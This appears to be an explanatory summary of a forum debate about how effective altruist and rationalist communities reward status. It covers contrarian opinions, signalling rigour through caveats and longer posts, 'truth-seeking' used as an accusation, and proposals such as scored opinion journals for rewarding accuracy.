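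If a community admires people who say unpopular true things, members can earn similar admiration by voicing shocking opinions, whether or not they are true. A major donor to effective altruist causes complained that welcoming people with fringe opinions had come to seem like a purity test.

People can also gain status by looking rigorous, since anyone can add a probability, a list of limitations or a note about confidence to a weak argument. On the Effective Altruism Forum, posts averaged 1,235 words, while those with at least 125 karma averaged about 2,600. Longer posts may score higher because good evidence takes longer to explain, or because readers mistake length for care.

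People can use the word "truth-seeking" to attack others. One forum member advised against accusing people of lacking it and suggested telling them they are wrong or lying instead, since the accused can answer those charges. Another compared the accusation, as people in Berkeley use it, to excommunication.

A defender replied that people can find a status motive for almost any human action, so finding one here does not show it is the real cause. The critic answered that the explanation is more convincing when each group predictably picks the values that make its own members look best. Even then, wanting esteem need not make people less accurate. As in the models of scientific credit, it does harm when members can earn esteem without being right.

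Other commenters therefore proposed tying rewards to events, so that people gain when they are right and lose when wrong. One suggested keeping a private journal of opinions and rereading it months later. Another pointed out that this would help only if the writer scored the old entries. A third recalled reading about someone who reread old journals and repeatedly found the same revelations, each of which had seemed new at the time.
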